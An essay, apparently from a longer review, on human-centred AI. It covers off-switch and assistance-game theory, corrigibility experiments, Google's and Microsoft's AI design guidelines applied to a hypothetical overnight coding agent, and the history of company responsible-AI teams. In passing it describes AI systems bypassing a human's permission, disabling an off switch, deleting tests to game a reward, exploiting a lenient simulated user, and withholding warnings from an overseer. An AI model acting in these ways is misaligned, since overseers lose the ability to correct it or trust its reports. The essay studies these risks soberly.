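If the AI always asks permission, a rational person with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average with that version. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2 on average. The expected value of always asking is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and requests permission only for new code. This is the best policy, and it bypasses the person half the time, even though the AI is uncertain and shares the person's goal, and the person makes no mistakes.

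If the AI could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and the expected value would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, sometimes makes the AI defer less. This matters for the overnight agent, which has read far more of the shop's code than the engineer has. A one-line request for permission wouldn't tell the engineer enough to decide well.

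*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition that the inventors of the off-switch game had already raised. If the machine can learn from another source what it would learn from the person, it may do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

### Whose preferences, and when

Assistance games also assume that a person has preferences that a machine could in principle discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions this, arguing that the approach treats facts about how people behave as rules for what a machine should do. Someone who keeps scrolling on their phone at midnight may not want to be doing it. A machine can also be unsure which preferences someone has while still assuming that they have consistent ones. One response is to let preferences leave some options unranked, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*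 (2025) recommends.

Russell treats many of the difficulties with this approach as open research problems. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would infer that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Machines also affect many people whose preferences conflict, such as a firm and the customers looking for its refund page. Preferences also change, so a machine might gradually lead people to want things that are easier to provide. Russell's first principle doesn't clearly forbid this, since a person with simpler tastes is easier to satisfy.

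### From Minecraft to chatbots

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a block-building computer game. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

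A standard learning method built almost nothing, apparently because it first learned that most blocks it placed were wrong. In AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, a neural network predicts what the person is building and what they will do next. The assistant then plans by simulating possible moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. A simulated player needed about 245 building actions alone and 179 with this assistant, which built about 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3 per cent.

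Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed similar ones, treating the correction as evidence about the goal, as the theory predicts. But the assistant had no off switch to disable, so the experiment didn't test whether it would accept being shut down.

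The project also shows how a training shortcut could undermine the theory. To make learning easier for the standard method, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a similar weakness in robots that infer goals in the ordinary way. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two good moves for the other shape. A robot that starts by giving the right shape a 30 per cent probability raises this to only 46 per cent after seeing the move, so it keeps building the other one. Nothing the person can do in that turn will stop it. The researchers propose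 a robot that assumes the person chooses moves partly to send a message. This method works exactly for a limited class of games, but they say the general problem still takes too much computation to solve while a robot is working.

Several projects apply these ideas to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which a second language model plays the user. The assistant weighs what it could learn from a question before asking it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask the questions that recover most of what a user left unsaid, including with simulated users who may run out of patience. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) rewards a coding assistant for increasing the effect of the person's own choices, though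 its experiments cover only competitive programming.

Simulated users bring back the problem of wrong models, because an agent trained on a poor imitation of people can learn its quirks instead of what people want. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user was so cooperative that any vague question prompted it to reveal the next part of its goal. The agent learned to keep asking whether there was anything else it should know, and the researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user.

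No leading AI company appears to train its main models by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues called RLHF the dominant method in 2025 and proposed assistance games for language models as future work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described RLHF as the conventional approach in July 2026. Companies can also train a model to defer by rewarding deference directly, an idea that *The Veto Variable* credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, but the off-switch theorem doesn't apply to deference learned this way. Language models also don't reliably ask questions when they should. In an experiment for *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave several models only part of a person's goal, and none of them asked a clarifying question unprompted.

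### Deferring overnight

Shneiderman relies on human control to make a supertool safe, whereas Russell relies on the machine's objective. A £200 spending cap works even if the agent's objective is badly wrong, but it protects only against the harm it was designed to limit. A machine with the right kind of uncertainty would also pause over dangers nobody had listed, but it offers little protection if its probabilities are wrong. Carey's hard-coded shutdown is closer to Shneiderman's interlocks than to Russell's principles. A firm can use both kinds of protection, and Carey's example is a good reason to keep the cap.

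CHAI is concerned that highly capable machines will pursue the wrong objective, with results that people may be unable to reverse. As a safeguard, it proposes machines that are uncertain about human preferences and treat what people do as evidence about them. This rules out much existing AI, because it excludes machines with a fixed objective except in tasks, such as chess, where people can state the objective completely. It does not limit how long a machine may work alone.

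So the overnight agent may work unattended if it treats the engineer's list of faults as evidence of what the firm wants. An agent that treats the list as its whole objective does not meet the center's standard, even if it has never done any damage. The firm can't tell which kind it has by checking the agent's permissions, because the difference is in how the developer trained it.

The right kind of agent would not wait for approval of everything. Suppose leaving a job until morning loses the firm 3. For the payment change with a 0.6 chance of being good, deferring is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so the agent waits. For a simple repair with a 0.99 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.01 chance of being worth −20, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring only 6.9, so the agent goes ahead.

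Now suppose the agent finds what looks like an unused copy of the orders table. Deleting a spare copy is worth +10, but deleting the real table is worth −2,000. If the agent estimates a 1 per cent chance that this is the real table, acting is worth about −10, so it leaves the table alone until the engineer arrives. If it estimates a 0.1 per cent chance, acting is worth about 8 and deferring about 7, so it deletes the table without asking.

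## Google's and Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products

In the same week of May 2019, Google and Microsoft each published advice for designers of AI products. These designers often start with a model that somebody else has trained, and only the people who train a model can give it the kind of uncertainty that CHAI recommends. The designers decide what users see, which buttons they get and when the product acts without asking for confirmation.

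The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, is an online manual for designers and product managers who want to follow "a human-centered approach to AI". Its six chapters cover topics from users' needs to handling errors, and each has a worksheet.

Jess Holbrook, one of the guidebook's creators, wanted designers to read it in the morning and change how they worked that afternoon. In Google Design's *AI and Design*, Holbrook says human-centred AI starts with people, because teams excited by a new technology tend to build something that looks impressive but meets no real need. This warning is more about wasted effort than danger. In the same conversation, Rachel Been, a creative director at Google, called the guidebook's statements "more suggestive than declarative".

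### Google's rule for automation

Google PAIR recommends automating tasks that are difficult or unpleasant, or that people need done on a large scale. Ideally, the people who do the task now should agree on the correct way to do it. Designers should augment a task instead if people enjoy it, if it earns them goodwill from others, or if they disagree about how to do it. The guidebook's more detailed conditions fit the overnight agent's work quite well:

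| Condition | Google PAIR's example | A job for the overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Automate:** people can't do the task, or a machine does it much better | Finding one value in thousands of spreadsheet rows | Finding every place where the code uses a faulty function |
| **Automate:** the task is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous | Checking a building for a gas leak | Repairing 200 broken links |
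| **Augment:** people enjoy the task | Writing music | Inventing a new feature |
| **Augment:** personal responsibility matters | Doing somebody a favour | Rewriting the shop's promise about refunds |
| **Augment:** the stakes are high | The work of pilots, doctors and police officers | Changing the payment code |
| **Augment:** people find it hard to explain what they want | Decorating a room | Making the checkout feel simpler |

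The rule applies to tasks rather than whole products, so a firm that followed it would treat the tasks on the engineer's list differently. It would let the agent repair broken links by itself but only propose changes to the payment code. Few of the mission statements and definitions described so far give such specific guidance.

The conditions can also conflict. The danger of a gas leak favours automation, but the high stakes favour a person. Designers can split that task by having a sensor detect the gas and a person decide what to do. It is harder to split an urgent repair at three in the morning, when customers can't pay and the engineer is asleep. PAIR doesn't rank the conditions, so the firm would have to decide which matters more.

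PAIR's main reason for caution when stakes are high is that people "often want to, or have to, remain in control". This reason depends on what users prefer and what the law or their job requires, whereas Shneiderman's is that control prevents accidents. If an engineer is happy to hand over the payment code to AI, much of PAIR's reason for keeping a person involved no longer applies, but Shneiderman's still does because the engineer's willingness doesn't make customers' card details any safer. PAIR's guidebook does include one reason based on consequences. In a separate list, PAIR warns against using AI where errors would be very serious and the gain is small, as when a navigation app suggests an off-road route to save a few seconds.

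PAIR says that even automated tasks should "almost always" have an option for human oversight, which it also calls "human-in-the-loop", and for intervention if necessary. It suggests letting users preview, test, edit or undo what the AI does. Editing and undoing go beyond oversight as defined earlier, because they let a person change the outcome.

An app that sorts holiday photos can easily provide these options. For the overnight agent, a preview is useless unless the agent waits for someone to look at it. The engineer can undo a code change in the morning, but not an email the agent has sent to 10,000 customers. PAIR doesn't say which cases "almost" leaves out.

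Oversight also requires a person to keep up with the machine. Been recalls a demonstration in which Google's software recognised objects too quickly for users to take in what had happened, and wonders whether designers should sometimes slow such features down. A short pause may help someone pointing a phone at a lamp, but it wouldn't help an engineer who has a whole night's work to check.

### Choosing what the AI aims for

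The same chapter of the guidebook covers the "reward function", the formula an AI model uses to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Google PAIR wants designers, product managers and engineers to write it together, and to begin by deciding which mistakes are worse. For example, people can die if a fire alarm misses a fire, whereas a false alarm is just annoying.

Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose the firm adds a filter that holds back risky changes until the engineer has seen them. Of the 1,000 changes the agent makes in a month, 10 would do serious damage. A cautious filter holds back 50 changes, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Its recall, the share of harmful changes it catches, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of held-back changes that are harmful, is only 18 per cent, so the engineer also checks 41 harmless changes.

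A more relaxed filter holds back 6 changes, 5 of them harmful, and lets another 5 harmful changes go live. Its precision is 83 per cent, but its recall is only 50 per cent. PAIR advises teams to base the balance on what users expect, and to test it with them. An engineer who is tired of false alarms might well prefer the relaxed filter, even though one deleted orders table would cost the firm far more than a few hours of checking.

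PAIR also recommends that the team imagine the machine has optimised the reward function perfectly, and ask what would happen to users, the people close to them and society. The goal of taking people to the best web page for their search passes this check, but the goal of holding their attention all day may not. If the firm rewarded its agent for reducing the number of failed tests, the exercise would quickly expose the problem, because the agent could get a perfect score by deleting every test.

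PAIR and Russell both worry about badly chosen objectives. Russell wants the machine to stay uncertain about what people want, while PAIR relies on monitoring, because a team probably won't foresee every pitfall. For an imaginary running app, PAIR advises the team to check the model if users reject more than 20 per cent of the suggested playlists and routes. Its template for such rules includes a measure, a threshold and the action the team will take.

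The firm could use the template to set a rule that the agent loses permission to put changes live if the engineer reverses more than 5 per cent of its repairs in a week. Anyone with the records could check whether the firm had followed the rule. It would work well against frequent small mistakes but do little about a rare disaster, since deleting the orders table once in 1,000 repairs is a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent.

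### From "almost always" to "appropriate"

Google PAIR updated the guidebook in May 2021. According to UX Collective (2026), this second edition added design patterns for common questions, such as how to introduce users to a new AI feature. Google's training session notice, *People-centered AI*, later promoted another update to teams building products with generative AI (models that produce text, images or code).

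By August 2025 the guidebook also had five principles, which Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces. The first is to design for "the appropriate level of user autonomy", meaning the user's autonomy, not the machine's. Designers should consider the user's task and expertise, and the effort it takes to steer the AI. They should find out when a user is willing to delegate and when to leave the user in full control.

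The newer principle improves on the older rule by taking account of the user's effort and expertise. Steering an agent can take so much effort that the user might as well do the job unaided, and a shopkeeper who can't read code gains little from a preview of it. But "appropriate" is much vaguer than the earlier conditions. An outsider could judge whether payment code is high-stakes, and so whether a firm had followed the 2019 advice. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a level of autonomy was inappropriate if the users had been willing to delegate. The newer principle also omits the advice that people should almost always be able to intervene.

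Another of the five principles, "Treat safety as an evolving endeavor", calls for safeguards at different levels of risk, in both the product and the model, and for teams to revise them as people find new uses for the product. It doesn't name a risk or a safeguard, so a team would need to look elsewhere for specific safeguards to build. There is a case for this vagueness, since the same principle has to cover an image generator and a coding agent, and Been had warned from the start that guidance on AI would have to change with the field.

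### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Microsoft's advice is shorter and much easier to check. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, set out 18 rules of a few words each, and grouped them by when a user would encounter them:

- **Initially.** "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do." A music service might introduce a song with "we think you'll like".
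- **During interaction.** "Time services based on context." A navigation app announces a turn in time for the driver to take it.
- **When wrong.** "Scope services when in doubt." A phone keyboard that can't tell which word the user is typing offers three or four.
- **Over time.** "Convey the consequences of user actions." A social network tells a user that hiding one advert will affect which others appear.

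The researchers collected 168 candidate guidelines from companies' products and guidance, articles for the public and academic papers. Three team members sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped any that were too vague, too specific to one kind of product or not really about AI, leaving 20. They cut "Build trust" because designers can't design for it directly. Eleven team members then spent an hour each looking for examples of the 20 guidelines in a total of 13 products or features. They merged some guidelines, split others and removed a few, which left 18.

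Some of the guidelines they removed or merged matter a great deal for agents. The list of 20 had included "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate". The evaluators found few examples of either and merged both into "Scope services when in doubt". They removed "be especially conservative in the beginning" because they couldn't observe it in a product's interface.

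Amershi and colleagues also excluded a principle that one of the team, Eric Horvitz, had published in 1999. Horvitz wanted a system to choose between acting and waiting for the user by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. CHAI's researchers later used much the same comparison to work out when a machine should defer. Amershi's team left the principle out because developers have to build it into the model, and the team wanted guidelines that an evaluator could check by looking at the screen. This made the guidelines testable but removed the only principle that directly addressed whether an agent should act when nobody is looking at a screen.

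In the main test, 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners examined 20 popular products, including email services, voice assistants and online shops. They reported 785 examples. The product followed a guideline in 313, broke one in 277 and did not clearly do either in 89. In the other 106, the practitioner thought the guideline didn't apply. Products often broke the guideline about explaining what the system had done. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines and preferred the new version of all but one.

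Microsoft tested its guidelines more than most design advice is tested. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared the sets from Apple, Google and Microsoft, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. But Microsoft tested whether practitioners could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, not whether products that followed them did less harm. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that self-driving features, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems may need special guidelines, and that a system could follow all 18 guidelines and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods.

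Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* still presents the 2019 guidelines, and so does a survey of the field, *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025). Microsoft has also added a workbook and a library of examples. Its *Design patterns* offers standard ways to carry out each guideline, because many teams had struggled to choose how to do so.

### The 18 guidelines and the overnight agent

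Although the practitioners tested features like song recommendations and route planning, each guideline has some application to the overnight agent:

| Guideline | What the firm or the agent would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Tell the engineer that the agent can change the live shop and spend money |
| 2. Make clear how well it can do it | Report how many of its past repairs failed |
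| 3. Time services based on context | Put changes live when few people are shopping |
| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Show each change beside the fault it should fix |
| 5. Match relevant social norms | Describe changes in the way the firm's programmers do |
| 6. Mitigate social biases | Check that a new fraud filter doesn't block customers with foreign names |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Let the engineer start a repair with one command |
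| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Let the engineer reject a repair just as easily |
| 9. Support efficient correction | Let the engineer edit a change or recover from it |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, when an instruction is unclear |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Record a reason for every change |
| 12. Remember recent interactions | Remember which repair the engineer rejected yesterday |
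| 13. Learn from user behaviour | Learn which kinds of repair the engineer tends to reverse |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Avoid sudden changes in how the agent works |
| 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let the engineer rate a single repair |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Warn that approving this repair means similar ones will go ahead unasked |
| 17. Provide global controls | Put the spending limit, working hours and forbidden data on one settings page |
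| 18. Notify users about changes | Announce when the agent gains a new ability |

Guideline 9 does the most to protect the orders table, because a firm that took it seriously would keep backups. But the evaluators in Microsoft's study judged products by using them for about an hour. They might have tried an "undo" button on a small change and recorded that the product followed the guideline, without discovering that the button couldn't restore a deleted table.

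Guideline 10 helps only when the agent is in doubt. If the agent is certain that the orders table is a spare copy, it can delete the table without breaking the guideline, much as Carey's faulty machine confidently takes its risky action. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the agent was in doubt. One practitioner in Microsoft's study complained that this guideline was difficult to judge without using the product for a long time.

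Guideline 17 can limit the damage from an agent that is confidently wrong, if the agent can't change the settings. The wording covers both a spending cap that the software enforces and a preference that the agent merely takes into account, but only the enforced cap would reliably prevent a £5,000 bill.

### What designers do with the guidebook

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners, mostly designers and product managers, to find out how designers use Google's advice (*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, 2023). The practitioners came from 23 product teams at 14 organisations and worked on products for tasks such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and screening job applicants.

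The researchers expected to hear mainly about product design, but the practitioners often used the guidebook to educate and persuade their colleagues. One presented its lessons to between 60 and 80 designers and managers. Others used it to agree on vocabulary or to win arguments, since a recommendation sounds less like personal taste when it comes from a published guide. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, often using Google's as a benchmark.

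Several practitioners said the guidebook had led them to add explanations, feedback and user controls to their products. It also helped teams ask whether anybody needed what they were building. One product manager described data scientists who were trying to predict when a search had found its last relevant result. When the team finally asked users, it learned that they cared only about the first three results.

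The advice often came too late to prevent trouble. Most practitioners learned of serious problems during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive. Some felt unable to question whether a product needed AI, because their job was to provide AI solutions. One practitioner who designed explanations for a product had to persuade colleagues to include them in its first version. Few had used the chapter on data, usually because their teams worked with models that were already trained. The section on reward functions is also hard to apply for a firm that rents a finished model, because it can't redo the training.

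Practitioners generally thought the guidebook had improved their products, but several found this hard to measure. The measures they mentioned were mostly rates of adoption, satisfaction, engagement and completed tasks, any of which could rise while a product did more harm. The sample was probably also biased in the guidebook's favour, since everyone in it had already used the guidebook and 16 of the 31 worked at Google.

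### Feeling in control

Microsoft's researchers have tested how people react to products that follow the guidelines. In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran one survey for each of the 18 guidelines. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary office products, Kelso and Ione, that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others that they worked well only sometimes. Everyone rated both products and chose one.

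Two of the surveys failed because participants didn't perceive the intended difference. In the other 16, which had 1,043 usable responses, 87 per cent of participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. The figure was 98 per cent for a spreadsheet that could explain its suggestions, but only 61 per cent for a document editor that chose definitions of acronyms to suit the user's workplace. Some of those who didn't prefer that editor worried that it would hide options or read their private files.

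The researchers also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in people's ratings came from whether the product followed the guideline. They counted 0.13 as a medium effect and 0.26 as a large one. Being able to edit a slide layout suggested by the AI had an effect of 0.32 on how much people felt in control. It would also have given them more actual control.

The email product instead made the decision for the user, holding back notifications when it judged that the user was busy. This too made people feel more in control, with an effect of 0.16. Li and colleagues noticed the tension, and five participants rejected the product because they wanted to decide for themselves. The overnight agent could produce the same feeling by holding back its warnings until morning, but the engineer would then have less chance to stop anything.

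People also trusted the spreadsheet more when it offered an explanation (a medium effect of 0.14), though they had no way to know whether the explanation was any good. The increase was slightly larger for the version that worked less well. Li and colleagues are concerned that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, and cite other research in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on AI. People may therefore check an agent's changes less carefully if it gives a plausible reason for each one.

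One of the two surveys that failed was for the second guideline, which is about telling users how often the system makes mistakes and so ought to be the best protection against misplaced trust. One product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of the 60 people who had read carefully enough to count, 22 saw no difference, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet in the 2019 study, a practitioner had rated "we think you'll like" as a clear application of this guideline. Apparently, cautious wording can satisfy an expert without telling ordinary users anything about errors. A figure, such as "3 of my last 100 repairs failed", would probably inform them better.

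These experiments can't show whether the guidelines prevent accidents. Participants read about products rather than using them, and the researchers avoided self-driving cars and healthcare because mistakes there can cause extreme harm. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 participants by how they approach problems, including whether they avoid risks with technology, and found 112 patterns that the overall results had hidden. A firm that tests its agent's warnings only on engineers who are comfortable taking risks with technology may learn little about how more cautious engineers will react.

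Advice on designing AI agents also covers how control feels to users. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) offers design patterns for products that range from making suggestions to acting autonomously, and aims to give users "a palpable sense of control". It also calls for systems that users can actually control. Designers need to test the two separately, because an attractive dashboard can make an engineer feel in control even if its stop button doesn't work.

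### What the guidelines rule out

Both companies are mainly concerned with harm to the user when the product makes a mistake, when the user trusts it too much, or when the user can't stop or correct a feature. Microsoft also covers unfair stereotypes, and Google also covers the long-term effects of a badly chosen reward function. Microsoft's guidelines offer little to the customers who can't find the refund page, because those customers aren't the agent's users. Google PAIR advises teams to look for people whom a product has unexpectedly harmed and talk to them, but in this case that would happen only after the page had moved. Its section on reward functions covers choosing the wrong objective, but not a machine that hides how it achieved a good score.

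The safeguards are honest information about what a product can do, easy ways to refuse or reverse its actions, and limits that users can set. Google adds thresholds that trigger a review and its rule about which tasks to automate. Many of these could become safety claims if a firm tied them to a particular harm. For example, a firm could claim that users can undo any change within a day, and one permanent deletion would refute it.

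Neither company's guidelines rule out a type of system. Google nearly rules out automation that nobody can interrupt, but "almost always" allows exceptions. None of Microsoft's 18 guidelines limits how long a machine may work alone. The overnight agent, as the firm has set it up, breaks Microsoft's guideline on correction because the engineer can't recover the orders table. With a backup, a settings page and a clear morning report, the agent could satisfy all 18 and still rewrite the payment code overnight. If it followed Google's 2019 advice on high stakes, it would leave that change to the engineer.

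## Company responsible-AI teams and the charge of branding

A product team can ignore design guidelines if nobody in the company makes it follow them. Several large technology companies have also employed responsible-AI teams to work on the ethics, fairness or safety of their AI products, some with "human-centred" in their name or mission. Critics suspect that the phrase is mostly branding, which lets a company look careful without taking more care. Judging that charge requires knowing what the teams could make their colleagues do and how long the teams lasted.

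### What companies promise

Werner Geyer and three colleagues at IBM Research published one of the fuller company definitions in 2022, and Guest quotes it. They describe human-centred AI as a discipline that aims to "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities" and "seeks to preserve human control" so that AI meets people's needs. Under their definition, systems should also work transparently, produce fair outcomes and respect privacy.

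A promise to preserve human control would exclude many products if read strictly, but IBM doesn't seem to read it that way. On its page about human-centred AI, IBM Research writes that some AI systems "operate entirely autonomously" while others only make recommendations. It finds a human element in all of them, because people design, operate and use them. This reasoning excludes no AI system, and it is close to Guest's reason for thinking that AI is necessarily human-centred.

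The promise to "augment rather than displace" people is also narrower than it sounds, because it does not cover employment. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that AI and automation could replace about 30 per cent of the company's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. IBM could reply that its researchers wrote about abilities, not jobs, and that a payroll clerk who loses a job keeps the skills. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), published that November, favours retraining so that workers can share in the benefits of AI.

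Google and Lenovo promise less than IBM, the only one of the three companies to mention human control. Google used to have a research group called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. According to Google Research's *Responsible AI*, the group's mission was to develop methods and best practices "to ensure AI systems are built responsibly", and "human-centered" described the perspective from which it worked. *What is human-centered AI (HCAI)?*, a page on which the computer maker Lenovo also advertises its workstations, describes an approach that "prioritizes human values, needs, and experiences" and improves people's well-being.

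### Who could say no

At Google, the team that reviewed products was separate from the group with "human-centered" in its name. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), an article on Google's blog, describes the two teams, which together had more than 200 people. Marian Croak's human-centred group did technical research, and Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team ran the company's ethics reviews.

Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes how those reviews worked in 2022. A product team "can request" one before a launch, which suggests that reviews were optional. Reviewers rated the risk to people and society and worked with the team on anything of medium or high risk. They could then approve the product, with or without conditions, or refuse approval. A council of senior research, product and business leaders made the final decision if a new application might affect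 several product areas. A year later Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects, and its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as the year before.

Panels like these did turn down business. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews, includes several cases described by the ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM. In one, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to build AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected the market for such software to become worth billions of dollars a year. Its committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in October 2020, because a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until researchers had made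 progress on the problem.

| Group | What it could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Google's human-centred technology group | Research and advise | A new scale of skin tones for testing products |
| Google's Responsible Innovation team | Review a product and refuse approval | An image generator that Google held back in 2022 |
| Google Cloud's ethics committee | Refuse a customer | AI for credit decisions |
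| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Advise | A memo on the risks of an image generator |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Delay a product and set conditions | Software that copies a voice, which it debated for more than two years |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Refuse a customer | Face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings |

Most of the groups that could refuse or delay something were review bodies of managers and specialists. The researchers and designers whose work best fitted the phrase "human-centred" could mostly just give advice, which a product manager under time pressure could decline.

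### What became of the teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams turn the company's principles into design decisions. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told them that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was "evolving" and would not go away. On 6 March 2023 the company told the remaining staff it was eliminating the team.

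The team had written a memo in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from a written description. In tests, prompts with an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The memo proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace to sell work by artists whose names people searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing either. Microsoft said that it had changed the tool before launch in response to the concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made other changes. An outsider could at least have checked whether Microsoft had blocked living artists' names by entering one in a prompt.

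Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, suggested that Microsoft had perhaps decided it was possible to focus too much on AI ethics. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and in May 2024 the company reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Microsoft still published an annual report on that work in 2025, and also set up a team that year to pursue "humanist superintelligence".

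Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said that it wanted them closer to the development of its main products. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that the company had laid off some of the team earlier that year. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex ones.

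Google has reorganised its teams repeatedly:

- **February 2021.** Google put its responsible-AI researchers under Croak, after a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led its ethical AI team. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, describe this as an attempt to stabilise the groups.
- **2022.** The Responsible Innovation team moved into the company's compliance office.
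- **April 2024.** Google's chief executive moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, wrote that this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently gone to Trust and Safety.
- **September 2026.** Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

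The last move worried some of the people involved. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect their users. Members feared that they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and would then no longer know what to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions concern about the team's independence. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen them.

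Google has now given closeness as a reason for moves both into and out of DeepMind. Placing reviewers with developers involves a real trade-off. They learn about problems early, but they may also report to the manager whose launch they would have to delay. A separate team is freer to object but may hear about the product too late. So the breakup of a central team doesn't prove that a company has stopped caring about safety. It would help to know whether the people who moved kept any power to stop a launch, but none of the companies' statements about these moves makes that clear.

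### What the work is like

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that company policies, everyday practice and results were only loosely connected. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launching products. Ethics was hard to quantify, and managers rewarded whatever improved the company's metrics. The workers lacked formal power and relied on relationships with colleagues, which frequent reorganisations broke up.

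As a result, people who raised a concern often did so at their own risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. Gebru's case at Google is the best known. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Interviews like these can't show how common such experiences are, but they explain why an advisory team may stay quiet about a product it thinks is unsafe.

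Smaller companies may have no such team. Maria Hartikainen and colleagues interviewed practitioners at Finnish AI developers for *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022) because industry's methods seemed to lag behind academic theory.

Developers' concerns may also differ from what users want. In *Where Is the Human in Human-Centered AI?* (2023), Bingley and colleagues asked 75 developers and 130 users of AI open-ended questions. Developers stressed ethics, privacy and security. Users' good experiences had more to do with AI's effect on their social lives, and they cared more about AI understanding them than about understanding AI. Bingley and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more attention to what people need in their lives. For safety, though, the developers' list may be the better guide, because users may not think about safeguards until something goes wrong.

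### A test for branding

To test whether the phrase is only branding, a reader can ask whether it has ever led the company to change or stop a product, and whether somebody outside the company could find out.

Google is a good test case because there are documents from the company, its investors and the press. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) also connects the phrase to the company's rules by referring to "the human-centered values manifested in Google's AI Principles", so decisions made under those principles can count as evidence about the phrase.

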